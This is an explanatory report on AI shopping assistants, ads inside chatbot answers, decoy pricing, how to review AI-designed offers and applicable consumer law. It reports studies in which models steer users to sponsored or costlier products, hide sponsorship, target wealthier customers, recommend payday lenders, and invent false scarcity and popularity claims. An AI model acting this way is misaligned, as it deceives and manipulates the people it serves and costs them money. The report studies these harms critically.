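People who used an assistant spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the customised version, averaging a little over €1, or about 7% of the budget. The more expensive purchases had no better Amazon ratings. But ratings are a rough measure of quality, and a T-shirt that lasts twice as long might not get a higher one, so the extra money may still have bought better products. With about 66 people per group, the €1 figure is a rough estimate.

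More surprisingly, ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending without instructions to do so. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to which products the assistants shortlisted. Amazon's search tends to favour products that sell well, whereas the assistants favoured established brands, which often charge more for the name. If this is right, an assistant can make shopping more expensive through its choice of products, even if it describes them all fairly.

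The customised version also used slightly warmer language. It told one shopper looking for a black T-shirt under €15 that paying a bit more would be an investment because the shirt would last longer. People who used an assistant reported less trust and found the task harder than people who searched, but they spent more.

Werner and colleagues reported an early result of this kind in 2024. Participants chose between two products after talking to a GPT-4 assistant that favoured one of them and had instructions not to lie. About 36% would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured it. The effect was about 45 points among people who didn't notice the steering and still about 30 points among those who did.

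In that experiment 61% noticed the steering, compared with 22% in the bookshop. An assistant that keeps returning to one product is easier to catch when there are only two. Because the choice was hypothetical, the 36% is a first sign that steering works. The later experiments with real rewards are better evidence of how large the effect is.

### Advertising inside an answer

Even outside a shop, an assistant can slip a product into an answer about almost anything. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that did this. It sorted each conversation into one of 576 topics and inferred the user's interests, personality and demographic details from what the person wrote. It then picked a suitable product at random from ten supposed bidders, and the model worked it into the reply.

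Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Even with the label, 49% noticed no advertising. Participants often saw that the chatbot had named a product but didn't think of it as an ad. Hardly anyone clicked on the label, and some asked the chatbot about its advertising instead.

People rated answers with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labeled, they trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. Once they learned how the system worked, they described it as manipulative. A company that looked only at satisfaction ratings would therefore conclude that it should remove the label.

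This study measured opinions, not purchases. Tang and Shin (2026), two members of the team, add in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants felt the chatbot had affected their decisions. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so the book experiment is better evidence on whether chatbots affect decisions.

### What models do with a hint

The bookshop assistant and the chatbot for the funds were told explicitly to promote something. A company might instead give only a hint and let the model decide how to act on it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Princeton and the University of Washington, tested this case in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with a system prompt suggesting that they prioritize certain airlines. A simulated customer asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between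 a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows results for five of them. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the customer asked for a particular unsponsored flight. It shows what share of the replies that brought up the sponsored alternative didn't mention the sponsorship.

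| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't mention the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models to recommend the expensive flight, but also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. A buyer who wants honest advice needs both impartial recommendations and disclosure, so a single trustworthiness score would hide this difference. None of the models gave false facts about the flights, and most of the newer ones stated the prices, so a check for false claims would have passed nearly all of these conversations.

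The models also recommended the expensive flight more often when customers seemed well off. On average they recommended it to 64% of customers with signs of a high income and 49% of those with signs of a low one. Customers who seemed prosperous therefore got worse advice, and they had no way of knowing that their job title caused it. When a customer could afford only the cheap flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time.

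Wu and colleagues also had a customer in financial trouble ask for advice while the system prompt promoted payday lenders, which give short-term, very expensive loans. The prompt told the models to mention the lenders only if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended them, while the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest usually reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, it mostly raised the rate, often above 90%. Such an instruction in a system prompt is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant will do.

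This study had no human participants, so it measures what models recommend, not what people would buy. Newer models have also replaced those it tested. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication on twelve models, found that an extra request from the user of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) removed the effect of sponsorship on all twelve, except for harmful products like the loans. The effect seems to depend a good deal on how the customer asks, and most customers won't know which words to add.

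### Were the buyers content?

A seller could argue that the people in these experiments got what they wanted, and the book experiment gives this some support. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the five conditions, so people the assistant persuaded valued their books about as much as those who used the search page. They also rated the experience as more satisfying.

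Salvi and colleagues then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by a negligible 1.2 points with search. A fall of 5 points from roughly 35% means that about one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. The rest kept it again, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction.

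But this is a weak test, because most participants evidently didn't care much which book they had, or whether they had one at all. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and about two thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar. People with so little at stake are easy to redirect and have little reason to regret it afterwards. Those who used an assistant enjoyed the process more, but they were no more confident that the book would suit them and no more likely to expect to read it.

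Buyers' contentment is also a poor test when they can't see what they missed. An investor with the worse provider may be happy because her savings grow and she never sees what the other provider would have paid. A traveller who never hears about a cheaper flight may be happy for the same reason. The seller's argument is reasonable for a novel, where the buyer's happiness is most of what matters, but it is much weaker for funds, insurance or phone contracts.

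Nobody yet knows how these effects change over time. Each experiment covered a single session, and no shopper had more than €15 at stake. A customer who uses the same assistant every week might trust it more, or might notice that it always recommends the expensive option. The fall after the debriefing suggests that it would hurt the seller if customers discovered the steering, as the research on decoys and distrust also found.

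The effects would probably be smaller for a laptop or a mortgage, where the stakes are higher and people compare offers and ask friends. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. On the other hand, they picked the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach the customers most likely to want its product and could refine its instructions over months.

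### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 businesses had advertised, that the ads reached 89 countries, and that ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported about 20,000 advertisers in late August. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告业务扩展至26个新国家和地区，已有逾10万广告商投放* (2026).

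A language model works out over several messages what a ChatGPT user is looking for, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. OpenAI says advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The article also describes a new picture format, which OpenAI planned to label and keep separate from the images users create, and checks meant to keep ads out of emotionally sensitive conversations.

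If the system works as described, it is much closer to chat placement in the book experiment, where 26.8% chose a sponsored book, than to active persuasion, where 61.2% did. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT's ads fit the conversation, while the sponsored books were chosen at random. It also assumes that the ads don't affect the answers, which users can't check from a single conversation. Someone outside the company could test this by asking the same questions many times with and without ads and comparing which brands the answers recommend.

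Assistants other than ChatGPT also show ads. Microsoft was already showing them in its Bing chatbot when Tang and colleagues ran their study in 2024, and Salvi and colleagues cite Google's AI search summaries as another example.

A retailer's own assistant can favour high-margin products without any sponsor to disclose, because the retailer profits from everything it sells. In April 2026 Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't, according to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. This figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to ask for help. Walmart could test this by offering Sparky to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves spend.

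## How to review an AI-designed offer

A reviewer can assess an offer in four steps: check its factual claims, measure how much the design shifts buyers' choices, find out whether buyers end up worse off, and judge whether the way it influences them is acceptable. The factual check comes first because a false claim must be removed however well it sells, and nobody should test one on customers.

Suppose a shop rents air purifiers. Each plan includes the machine and a supply of filters, and runs for at least 12 months. The shop asks a language model for a page that would get more customers to choose the Plus plan, and the model's proposed page includes a new plan called Flex.

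| Plan | Price per month | New filters per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | €12 | 2 |
| Plus | €18 | 4 |
| Flex | €19 | 3 |

Flex is a decoy. It costs more than Plus but includes fewer filters, though more than Basic. The model also wrote a description of Plus: "Captures 99% of pollen and runs whisper-quiet. A fresh filter every season keeps your air at its cleanest. Most families choose Plus." It put "Only 3 left" under the price. According to the manual, a filter lasts six months in most homes and three months in homes with pets or smokers.

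### Check every claim

The reviewer splits the page into single claims and asks the shop for the evidence behind each one. The claim "Most families choose Plus" is false because sales records show that 22% of customers chose it before the redesign. "Only 3 left" is also false because the warehouse holds 412 purifiers. The model wrote that number without any stock data.

The pollen and noise claims are harder to judge. The manufacturer's laboratory measured the 99% figure at the highest fan speed and the whisper-level noise at the lowest. Both claims are true, but most buyers will expect a machine that does both at once. Sunstein's distinction between lying and deceiving, in *Manipulation*, applies here. One of his examples is an airline ticket advertised at "just $199" when extra fees bring it to $299, which deceives the buyer even though the seller hasn't lied.

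The reviewer can find such cases by asking a few people outside the firm to read the page and write down what they believe about the product, then comparing their answers with the facts. If nobody mentions the 12-month minimum, for example, the page needs to state it more clearly.

A true stock message can mislead in the same way. Suppose the shop connects the "Only 3 left" message to its stock system, so that it appears only when three purifiers are left. If 200 more arrive every Tuesday, buyers still have no reason to hurry. Adding "more on Tuesday" would make the message honest, though the shop would probably sell fewer purifiers.

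If the model writes a new description for every visitor, the reviewer can't read them all, and a clean sample doesn't show that the rest are free of faults. If 14% of all descriptions were faulty, the chance of drawing 20 clean ones would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. So 20 clean descriptions rule out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 14%. For *n* clean descriptions, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large samples. The reviewer needs 299 clean descriptions to bring the limit below 1%.

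The limit applies only to the setup that produced the sample. The reviewer should therefore use the shop's real system prompt and a realistic mix of customers, and draw a new sample when the shop changes the model.

### Measure the shift in choices

The next step is to compare the new page with a neutral version. No page is completely neutral, but a reasonable version lists Basic and Plus in random order, gives the same checked facts about both, and has no decoy or stock message. The shop's software then randomly assigns each visitor to one version.

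How many buyers this takes depends on the size of the effect. Let *p*₁ be the share choosing Plus on the neutral page and *p*₂ the share on the new page. The number of buyers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a design with no effect would produce a "significant" difference in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 80%. For a rise from 22% to 27%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3687 / 0.0025, or about 1,160 buyers in each group. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number, so a rise from 22% to 24.5% would take about 4,500 per group.

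Many published experiments are smaller than this. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between a search page and a neutral chat assistant, but they had only about 400 people per group. A test of that size has less than a 40% chance of detecting a real rise from 22% to 27%, so the result is weak evidence that the assistant made no difference.

A shop that tests many versions of an offer can find a winner by chance alone. Suppose the model writes 50 descriptions, none of which has any real effect, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a winner. The shop should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false winners. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A supplier who presents a "significant" winner without mentioning the other 49 versions has given almost no evidence that the description works.

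The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new visitors, which takes another 2,320 buyers. The shop could instead apply a stricter significance level of 0.1% (5% divided by 50) to every version, but then each group would need about 2,500 buyers, or roughly 128,000 in total for the 50 versions and the neutral page.

The shop also has to count the visitors who leave without buying. In *Social inferences from choice context* (Bogard, Reiff and colleagues, 2024), the source of the distrust findings described earlier, 402 people imagined shopping for binoculars on Amazon. When a seller's page included a decoy, 84% said they would choose the target if they bought from that seller, compared with 72% without one. But the share who preferred to keep looking at other sellers rose from 74.5% to 83%.

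If the people who stayed had the same tastes as everyone else, about 18 of every 100 visitors would buy the target without the decoy and 14 would buy it with the decoy. A seller who looked only at buyers would see the target's share rise by 12 percentage points, even though its sales fell by more than a fifth.

Comparing two complete pages shows only the combined effect of their differences. To find out which element caused the shift, the shop can switch the decoy and the new description on or off independently for each visitor, which gives four versions. Every buyer then counts in both comparisons, so the shop can test two elements with 2,320 buyers about as well as one, provided that neither changes the other's effect much. A true stock message needs its own test because it can run only on days when few purifiers are left.

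### Find out whether buyers are worse off

A rise from 22% to 27% isn't harmful in itself. If the five extra Plus customers in every hundred all have dogs, they have benefited from the page. Several outcomes can help distinguish benefit from harm, but all of them can be misleading.

The clearest sign of harm is that customers choose a dominated option, as in the experiment with the two index funds. Flex customers pay €12 a year more than Plus customers and get one filter fewer, and no difference in taste can explain that choice. But hardly anyone picks an obvious decoy. In two experiments where Bogard and colleagues offered short paid tasks, only seven of 299 people chose the dominated one. Counting Flex customers therefore misses the main way Flex costs buyers money, which is by moving them from Basic to Plus.

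Checking an offer for a dominated option, one that is worse than another in some way and better in none, works better where the dominance is hard to see. Bogard and colleagues cite research on firms that offer health plans with high and low deductibles (the amount patients pay before the insurance does). About half of these firms include a plan that costs more than another without ever covering more.

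Another sign is that customers spend more for equal quality. Plus costs €72 a year more than Basic, but by the manual's figures, a household without pets or smokers gets nothing useful for the extra money. The average rise of 5 points doesn't show who is paying the extra, so the shop needs to split the results by type of household.

| Household | Share of buyers | Chose Plus on the neutral page | Chose Plus on the new page |
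|---|---|---|---|
| No pets or smokers | 60% | 10% | 18% |
| Pets or smokers | 40% | 40% | 40.5% |
| All | 100% | 22% | 27% |

In this example, almost all of the rise comes from people who don't need the extra filters. Out of every 1,000 buyers, 48 such households now pay €72 more a year, about €3,500 in total. Only two households with pets or smokers switch to the plan that suits them.

Results for groups are less certain than the average. With 1,160 buyers per version, the two groups' rises differ by 7.5 points, with a margin of error of 7.3, so the shop should repeat the test. It should also choose the groups in advance, because searching through 50 groups will produce false alarms, just as testing 50 descriptions produces false winners. Good candidates are groups with different needs and those that may find the offer harder to judge, such as first-time customers or people reading in a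 second language.

Spending can be a misleading measure of whether customers chose well, because the quality of a choice is hard to judge. Someone with a severe allergy may be right to want four filters even without a pet. Lower spending isn't always better, since a dog owner on Basic saves money but uses each filter three months too long.

Shops already record returns and cancellations, which makes them convenient measures, but the overall rates understate the harm to customers whose choice the page changed. Suppose 10% of customers who would have chosen Plus anyway cancel during a trial period, compared with 30% of those whom the new page moved to Plus. On the new page, 22 of every 27 Plus customers are in the first group and five are in the second, so the overall cancellation rate is (22 × 10% + 5 × 30%) / 27, or 13.7%. The overall rate rises by less than 4 points even though the second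 group cancels three times as often as the first. Detecting that rise takes about 1,200 Plus customers per version, roughly four times as many as the choice test supplies.

A low cancellation rate may also mean that cancelling is difficult, or that customers never learn they are overpaying. For example, a household without pets that changes its filter every three months will not notice that it is overpaying.

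The shop can check whether buyers understood the offer by asking them after the purchase what they will pay over 12 months and how often a home like theirs needs a new filter. Asking before the purchase would make them read more carefully than usual. Good answers don't prove the design is harmless, because people can understand an offer and still be influenced by a decoy. In the binoculars experiment, 43 of the 402 participants got a question about the dominated option wrong, and the decoy still raised the target's share.

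Measuring regret after disclosure comes closest to asking buyers to judge the offer themselves. The shop explains to a random sample of Plus customers how it designed the page and lets them switch to Basic for free. It does the same with Plus customers who bought from the neutral page and compares how many in each group switch.

The result depends heavily on the details of the test. Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 for their book because almost everyone in a pilot had accepted $2. At $2, hardly anyone in any group would have kept the book, so the test could not have detected a difference between groups. Switching plans also takes effort, so some customers will stay on Plus out of inertia. Others may switch because the explanation annoyed them, even if Plus suits them.

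All these measures concern money or satisfaction with the purchase. Chen and colleagues also list loss of privacy and wasted time and attention among the harms of deceptive design. The reviewer can record which personal details each version collects and how long it takes to sign up and to cancel.

### Does a truthful decoy manipulate buyers?

An offer can benefit people and still manipulate them, so the reviewer has to judge the means separately from the result. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a man whose friends want him to stay sober for an evening. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He agrees that he shouldn't drink, and the articles work, but his friends have manipulated him because he doesn't know they are trying to influence him. Friends who openly tempt him with martinis do him more harm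 without manipulating him.

The Flex option passes the factual check because its price and number of filters are correct. The argument that it still manipulates buyers has three premises: the shop added it only to change how Plus compares with Basic, it works through an error that buyers would reject if they recognized it, and the shop relies on buyers not noticing.

To determine whether the shop added Flex only to change the comparison, the reviewer can rely mostly on records: the prompt, the model's reasons for proposing Flex and the shop's sales forecast. If the shop expected to sell almost no Flex plans, it added Flex only to change the comparison.

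The records matter because a pricing mistake could produce the same three plans. In one of Bogard and colleagues' experiments, most people who thought an internet provider had made a mistake by listing a decoy assumed that it had set the price by accident. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, argue that there is no manipulation without an intention to influence. For example, someone whose yawn makes others yawn without deciding to has not manipulated them. If every influence that bypasses reason counted as manipulation, almost everything would, and few ordinary decisions would deserve respect.

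Nys and Engelen's account and that of Susser and colleagues both give the reviewer a reason to ask for the prompt, because both consider intentions. Nys and Engelen criticise Susser and colleagues for paying too little attention to intentions, but Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends the influence to be hidden.

A seller can reply that all selling frames choices. This reply is strongest against Sunstein (2016), who in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't do enough to engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. In *Manipulating System 2 and the Illusion of Caveat Emptor*, van Osselaer (2016) argues that by this definition "you can't not manipulate", because almost anything a marketer does, including the order of the information, makes some options stand out more than others, often without buyers realising.

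The reply may excuse putting Plus first, but it is a poor defence of including Flex. The shop could have listed only two plans instead of adding a third that it didn't expect to sell.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that Flex works through an error. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* treats the attraction effect as a decision error and reports that it shrinks or disappears when people think about how they might regret their choice. The effect stays as strong or gets stronger when people have to justify their choice to others. A buyer who asks herself whether she will be glad of the extra filters may therefore ignore Flex, while one who has to justify the purchase to her partner may use Flex as an argument for it.

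But a change of preference isn't always an error. Sher (2022) points out that different sets of options can give people different information, and that a person who responds to it may be reasoning well. Someone who knows nothing about filters might reasonably infer that if the shop can charge €19 for three, four for €18 must be good value.

The buyer's reasoning is sound, however, only if the shop hopes to sell Flex. If the shop added Flex to prompt that reasoning, she has drawn a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. Sher's point therefore shows that she isn't being irrational, but it doesn't justify adding Flex for that purpose.

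A dominated plan can inform buyers if there is an honest reason for offering it. Bogard and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in an internet provider from −7 to +7. Trust averaged 1.09 with two sensible plans and −1.49 with an unexplained decoy. It averaged 1.04 when the page showed that a limited-time discount had made the better plan cheaper than the worse one. If Plus normally costs €24 and really is on sale this month, a buyer can learn from the comparison with Flex that now is a good time to sign up. If the model invented the €24, the offer fails the factual check.

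Barnhill (2016) argues in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think* that people rightly respond to many things without deliberating, and that a manipulator can exploit this by supplying "bad inputs". Her account fits the low-stock message because hurrying when supplies are short is a sensible habit, and the false number takes advantage of it. The account also fits Flex better than Sunstein's definition does, since a buyer comparing three plans may deliberate more than one comparing two.

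Susser and colleagues add that deciding how much reflection is "sufficient" is a value judgement, so two reviewers could apply Sunstein's definition to the same page and disagree. Barnhill's approach is easier to use, because reviewers can check the shop's records to see whether an input is bad.

The weakest premise is that the shop relies on buyers not noticing what the decoy is for. When Bogard and colleagues showed people an internet provider's menu with a decoy, 63% thought the company was trying to sell them the plan that was better than the decoy. In the binoculars experiment, 45% of people who saw the decoy said they had wondered what kind of company would offer such a choice, compared with 15% of those who didn't. On Susser and colleagues' account, a decoy doesn't manipulate a buyer who recognises its purpose, so the same page may manipulate some visitors and not others.

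Sunstein doubts that manipulation can be defined as hidden influence, because it is unclear what the influencer would have to reveal. Buyers can hardly be expected to know the research on the attraction effect. Susser and colleagues reply that people need only a rough idea of why something is there. Smokers understand why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture, even if they know no psychology. Buyers normally assume that a shop lists a plan because it hopes to sell it, but that assumption is wrong for Flex.

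The reviewer can't tell what each buyer noticed, so Susser and colleagues propose looking for manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The test is then whether the shop tried to hide its purpose and exploit a weakness, even if some buyers saw through the attempt.

Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it works. To test a decoy for this, the shop could show half its visitors a note saying "We list Flex to make Plus look like better value". If the decoy no longer raises Plus sales among those visitors, it depended on buyers' ignorance. If it still does, Strudler's condition isn't met, although the decoy may be objectionable for other reasons. If the shop refuses to run the test because the note would embarrass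 it, that is also useful evidence for the reviewer.

The argument therefore succeeds against Flex as the shop planned it, at least for buyers who believe Flex is a genuine offer. It fails against a dominated plan left over from a real discount, and it is weak where most buyers recognize the decoy.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation interferes with how people decide, whatever they end up choosing. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. On this view, a defender can't clear the offer by pointing out that 22 of every 27 Plus customers would have chosen Plus anyway, and the measured shift of 5 points doesn't include everyone the shop has manipulated. But those 5 points are the cases in which manipulation cost someone money, and a reviewer with limited time should deal with them first.

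### Tailored offers

A model can make an offer's design better or worse by adapting it to each visitor. Susser and colleagues think manipulation can occur without targeting, but that targeting makes it more worrying because a seller who knows a person's particular weakness can exploit it more effectively.

Uber drivers who tried to log off received messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330". Susser and colleagues think these messages pressure drivers without manipulating them, because the pressure is open and not closely targeted. They would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly matched the earnings goals to each driver's unpaid bills.

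The purifier shop's assistant might ask whether a customer has pets and recommend Plus to those who do. This tailoring responds to a need, and customers can see why the question matters. But if the assistant infers from a customer's late-night messages that she is anxious about her child's asthma, and then mentions the asthma whenever she hesitates over the price, it exploits her fear. Even if everything it says is true, she probably doesn't know that the model chose those statements because she seemed anxious.

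The reviewer should ask which customer data the model receives and compare its recommendations for customers with the same needs but different moods, incomes or levels of knowledge. The shop cannot test each personal message separately, because only one person sees it, but it can randomly assign visitors to the tailored or untailored system and test both groups' choices and any harm in the same way.

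Tailoring also affects how serious the manipulation is. Sunstein finds the ethical objections stronger when the manipulator's motives are more self-interested and when the attempt to bypass deliberation is more successful. A system that learns which customers respond to Flex and shows it only to them meets both conditions.

### Designs that nobody asked for

The purifier shop asked the model to promote Plus, but other shops get deceptive elements without requesting them. This is a problem for any account that requires an intention. Nys and Engelen avoid the question of whether software can intend anything by treating a commercial page as a tool. The intentions behind a tool such as a billboard are those of the company that pays for it.

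This works when the company designs the page on purpose. It works less well for an owner who asks for "a page that sells more", gets one with Flex on it and publishes it without noticing. She intends to make sales but not to conceal anything, so on both accounts she has not manipulated anyone. Her customers still lose the same €72 a year as if she had planned it, which is a good reason for a reviewer to measure harm even when the records show no bad intention.

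The test results may show that hardly anyone buys Flex, that it raises sales of Plus, and that most of the new Plus customers don't need the filters. If the owner keeps Flex after learning this, she has decided to use the design for its effect, even though she didn't invent it.

An automated system that generates pages, tests them and keeps the most profitable one may settle on Flex without anyone having looked at it. The idea of a manipulative practice partly covers this case, because it depends on what a reasonable person should expect. Business goals in a prompt are known to make deceptive elements more common, so a shop that gives a model only a sales target and never checks the result should expect to publish some.

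## Which laws apply

Most consumer law predates language models and applies to an offer regardless of who or what designed it. Four practices at the shop that rents air purifiers can show what the main legal systems allow and prohibit. In the open decoy, the shop shows every visitor the Flex plan with its true price and number of filters, but lists it only to make Plus look better. The invented stock message is "Only 3 left," shown when the warehouse holds 412 machines. In the tailored decoy, the shop's software infers from a customer's late-night messages that she is anxious about her child's asthma, and shows Flex to her and people like her because they are easy to push toward Plus. The hidden instruction is a line in the assistant's system prompt to recommend Plus whenever it can and never to mention this.

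The table gives likely outcomes under the laws in force in early December 2026. Only the stock message is a routine case, and the other entries are predictions.

| Practice | EU | UK | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open decoy | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Almost certainly lawful | Probably lawful |
| Invented stock message | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Tailored decoy | Probably unlawful, but hard to prove | Probably unlawful, but hard to prove | Unclear | Unclear |
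| Hidden instruction | Unlawful if it produces false advice or hides a payment | Same as in the EU | Same as in the EU | Unlawful if it disguises an advertisement |

### The EU's general test

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has turned into national law. It covers all trade with consumers, online and offline. An annex lists practices that are always unfair. Other practices are unfair if they mislead or pressure the average consumer into a decision she would not otherwise have made. Under a general clause, a practice is also unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (roughly, the care and good faith of an honest trader) and materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour. A distortion is material if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision and so changes what she decides.

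The invented stock message clearly breaches the directive, which forbids misleading claims about a product's availability. The annex separately bans false claims that an offer will last only a very short time, such as the newspaper's countdown clock. The authority can order the shop to provide evidence for its stock claim and treat the claim as false if the shop can't, so the authority doesn't have to prove that the warehouse was full.

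The open decoy is a harder case because every fact is correct. But true information can still be misleading if its overall presentation deceives people, including about the trader's motives. An authority could argue that buyers believe the shop hopes to sell Flex. It would then have to show that this belief changes the average consumer's decision. In the shop's own test, the decoy raised the share of buyers choosing Plus from 22% to 27%, so about five in a hundred decided differently. According to the directive's preamble, the average consumer test is a matter of judgement, not statistics, so a court could decide either way on those figures.

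The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in *Compass Banca* (2024). An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the Italian competition authority objected that customers would see the two as a package. The court accepted that an average consumer, although reasonably well informed and observant, can have cognitive biases. But it also held that presenting the two products together was not always unfair. A court would probably treat decoys the same way and find a particular one unfair only if there was evidence of how it affected buyers.

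The tailored decoy is riskier for the shop. If a trader can foresee that a practice will mainly affect an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, authorities judge it by its effect on that group. The Commission suggested in 2021 guidance that a highly personalised practice can even be judged by its effect on the one person who received it. The directive's ban on aggressive practices also covers pressuring a customer by exploiting a misfortune that the trader knows about and that is serious enough to impair her judgement. A child's illness might qualify, but it is unclear whether the shop "knows" about the mother's anxiety if only its software has inferred it. Data protection law may be easier to apply. The child's asthma is health data, and under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) a shop would normally need explicit consent to use it for marketing.

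A shop's assistant may promote the shop's products, as a sales clerk does. The directive requires traders to reveal their commercial intent only if it isn't apparent from the context, so the hidden instruction to favour Plus is probably lawful in itself. The shop breaks the law if the assistant claims to be neutral, or if it tells a household without pets or smokers that it needs four filters a year when the manual says two. A payment from a filter manufacturer would add another problem, because the annex has banned undisclosed paid placement in search results since 2022. A court would have to decide whether an assistant's reply to a typed question counts as a search result.

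### The rules on platforms and manipulative AI

Two newer EU laws deal with manipulation more directly, but they cover fewer cases.

| Law | Whom it binds | What an authority must show | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any trader dealing with consumers | A listed practice, or a likely change in the average consumer's decision | National law must allow at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in coordinated cross-border cases |
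| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | An interface that deceives, manipulates or otherwise materially impairs free decisions | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Manipulation or exploitation, material distortion, and actual or likely significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which store other people's content or offers and show them to the public. It therefore covers a marketplace but not the purifier shop's own website, and it exempts micro and small companies. It also doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as a deliberate gap. Since the directive covers almost everything a trader does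 to sell to consumers, Article 25 adds little protection in online shopping.

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

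The threshold of "significant" harm excludes most shopping. A household that pays €72 a year for filters it doesn't need has lost money, but hardly enough to meet that threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count financial and psychological harm as well as physical harm. They also consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. One of their examples is a system that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income areas who are in a desperate financial situation. An assistant that steers a customer with money troubles to payday lenders comes much closer to this example than one that sells air purifiers.

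The tailored decoy also does not fit the list of vulnerabilities well. A mother's anxiety about her child is neither age nor disability, and arguably not a social or economic situation. An authority would have to classify the decoy as a manipulative technique instead. The act's preamble states that ordinary commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws.

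The guidelines are stricter on intent. They also cover systems that manipulate people without being told to, for example because they learned manipulative techniques from their training data. A shop whose assistant causes serious harm therefore can't defend itself by showing that its prompt didn't ask for manipulation.

In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of member states agreed on amendments to the AI Act that postpone the rules for high-risk systems and ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The amendments leave the two bans on manipulation unchanged. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since August 2026. The purifier shop's customers could know they are talking to an AI system without knowing what the shop has told it to sell.

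### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100. It will become law only if Parliament and the Council agree on a text, and they may change it a great deal. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) cite a timetable under which the whole act would apply by 2030 at the latest.

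The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the directive's general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices and its list of banned practices. But it puts them in a regulation, which applies directly in every member state and would replace 27 national versions. The Commission also chose a regulation because it wants to investigate some EU-wide cases itself and can enforce only directly applicable rules. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

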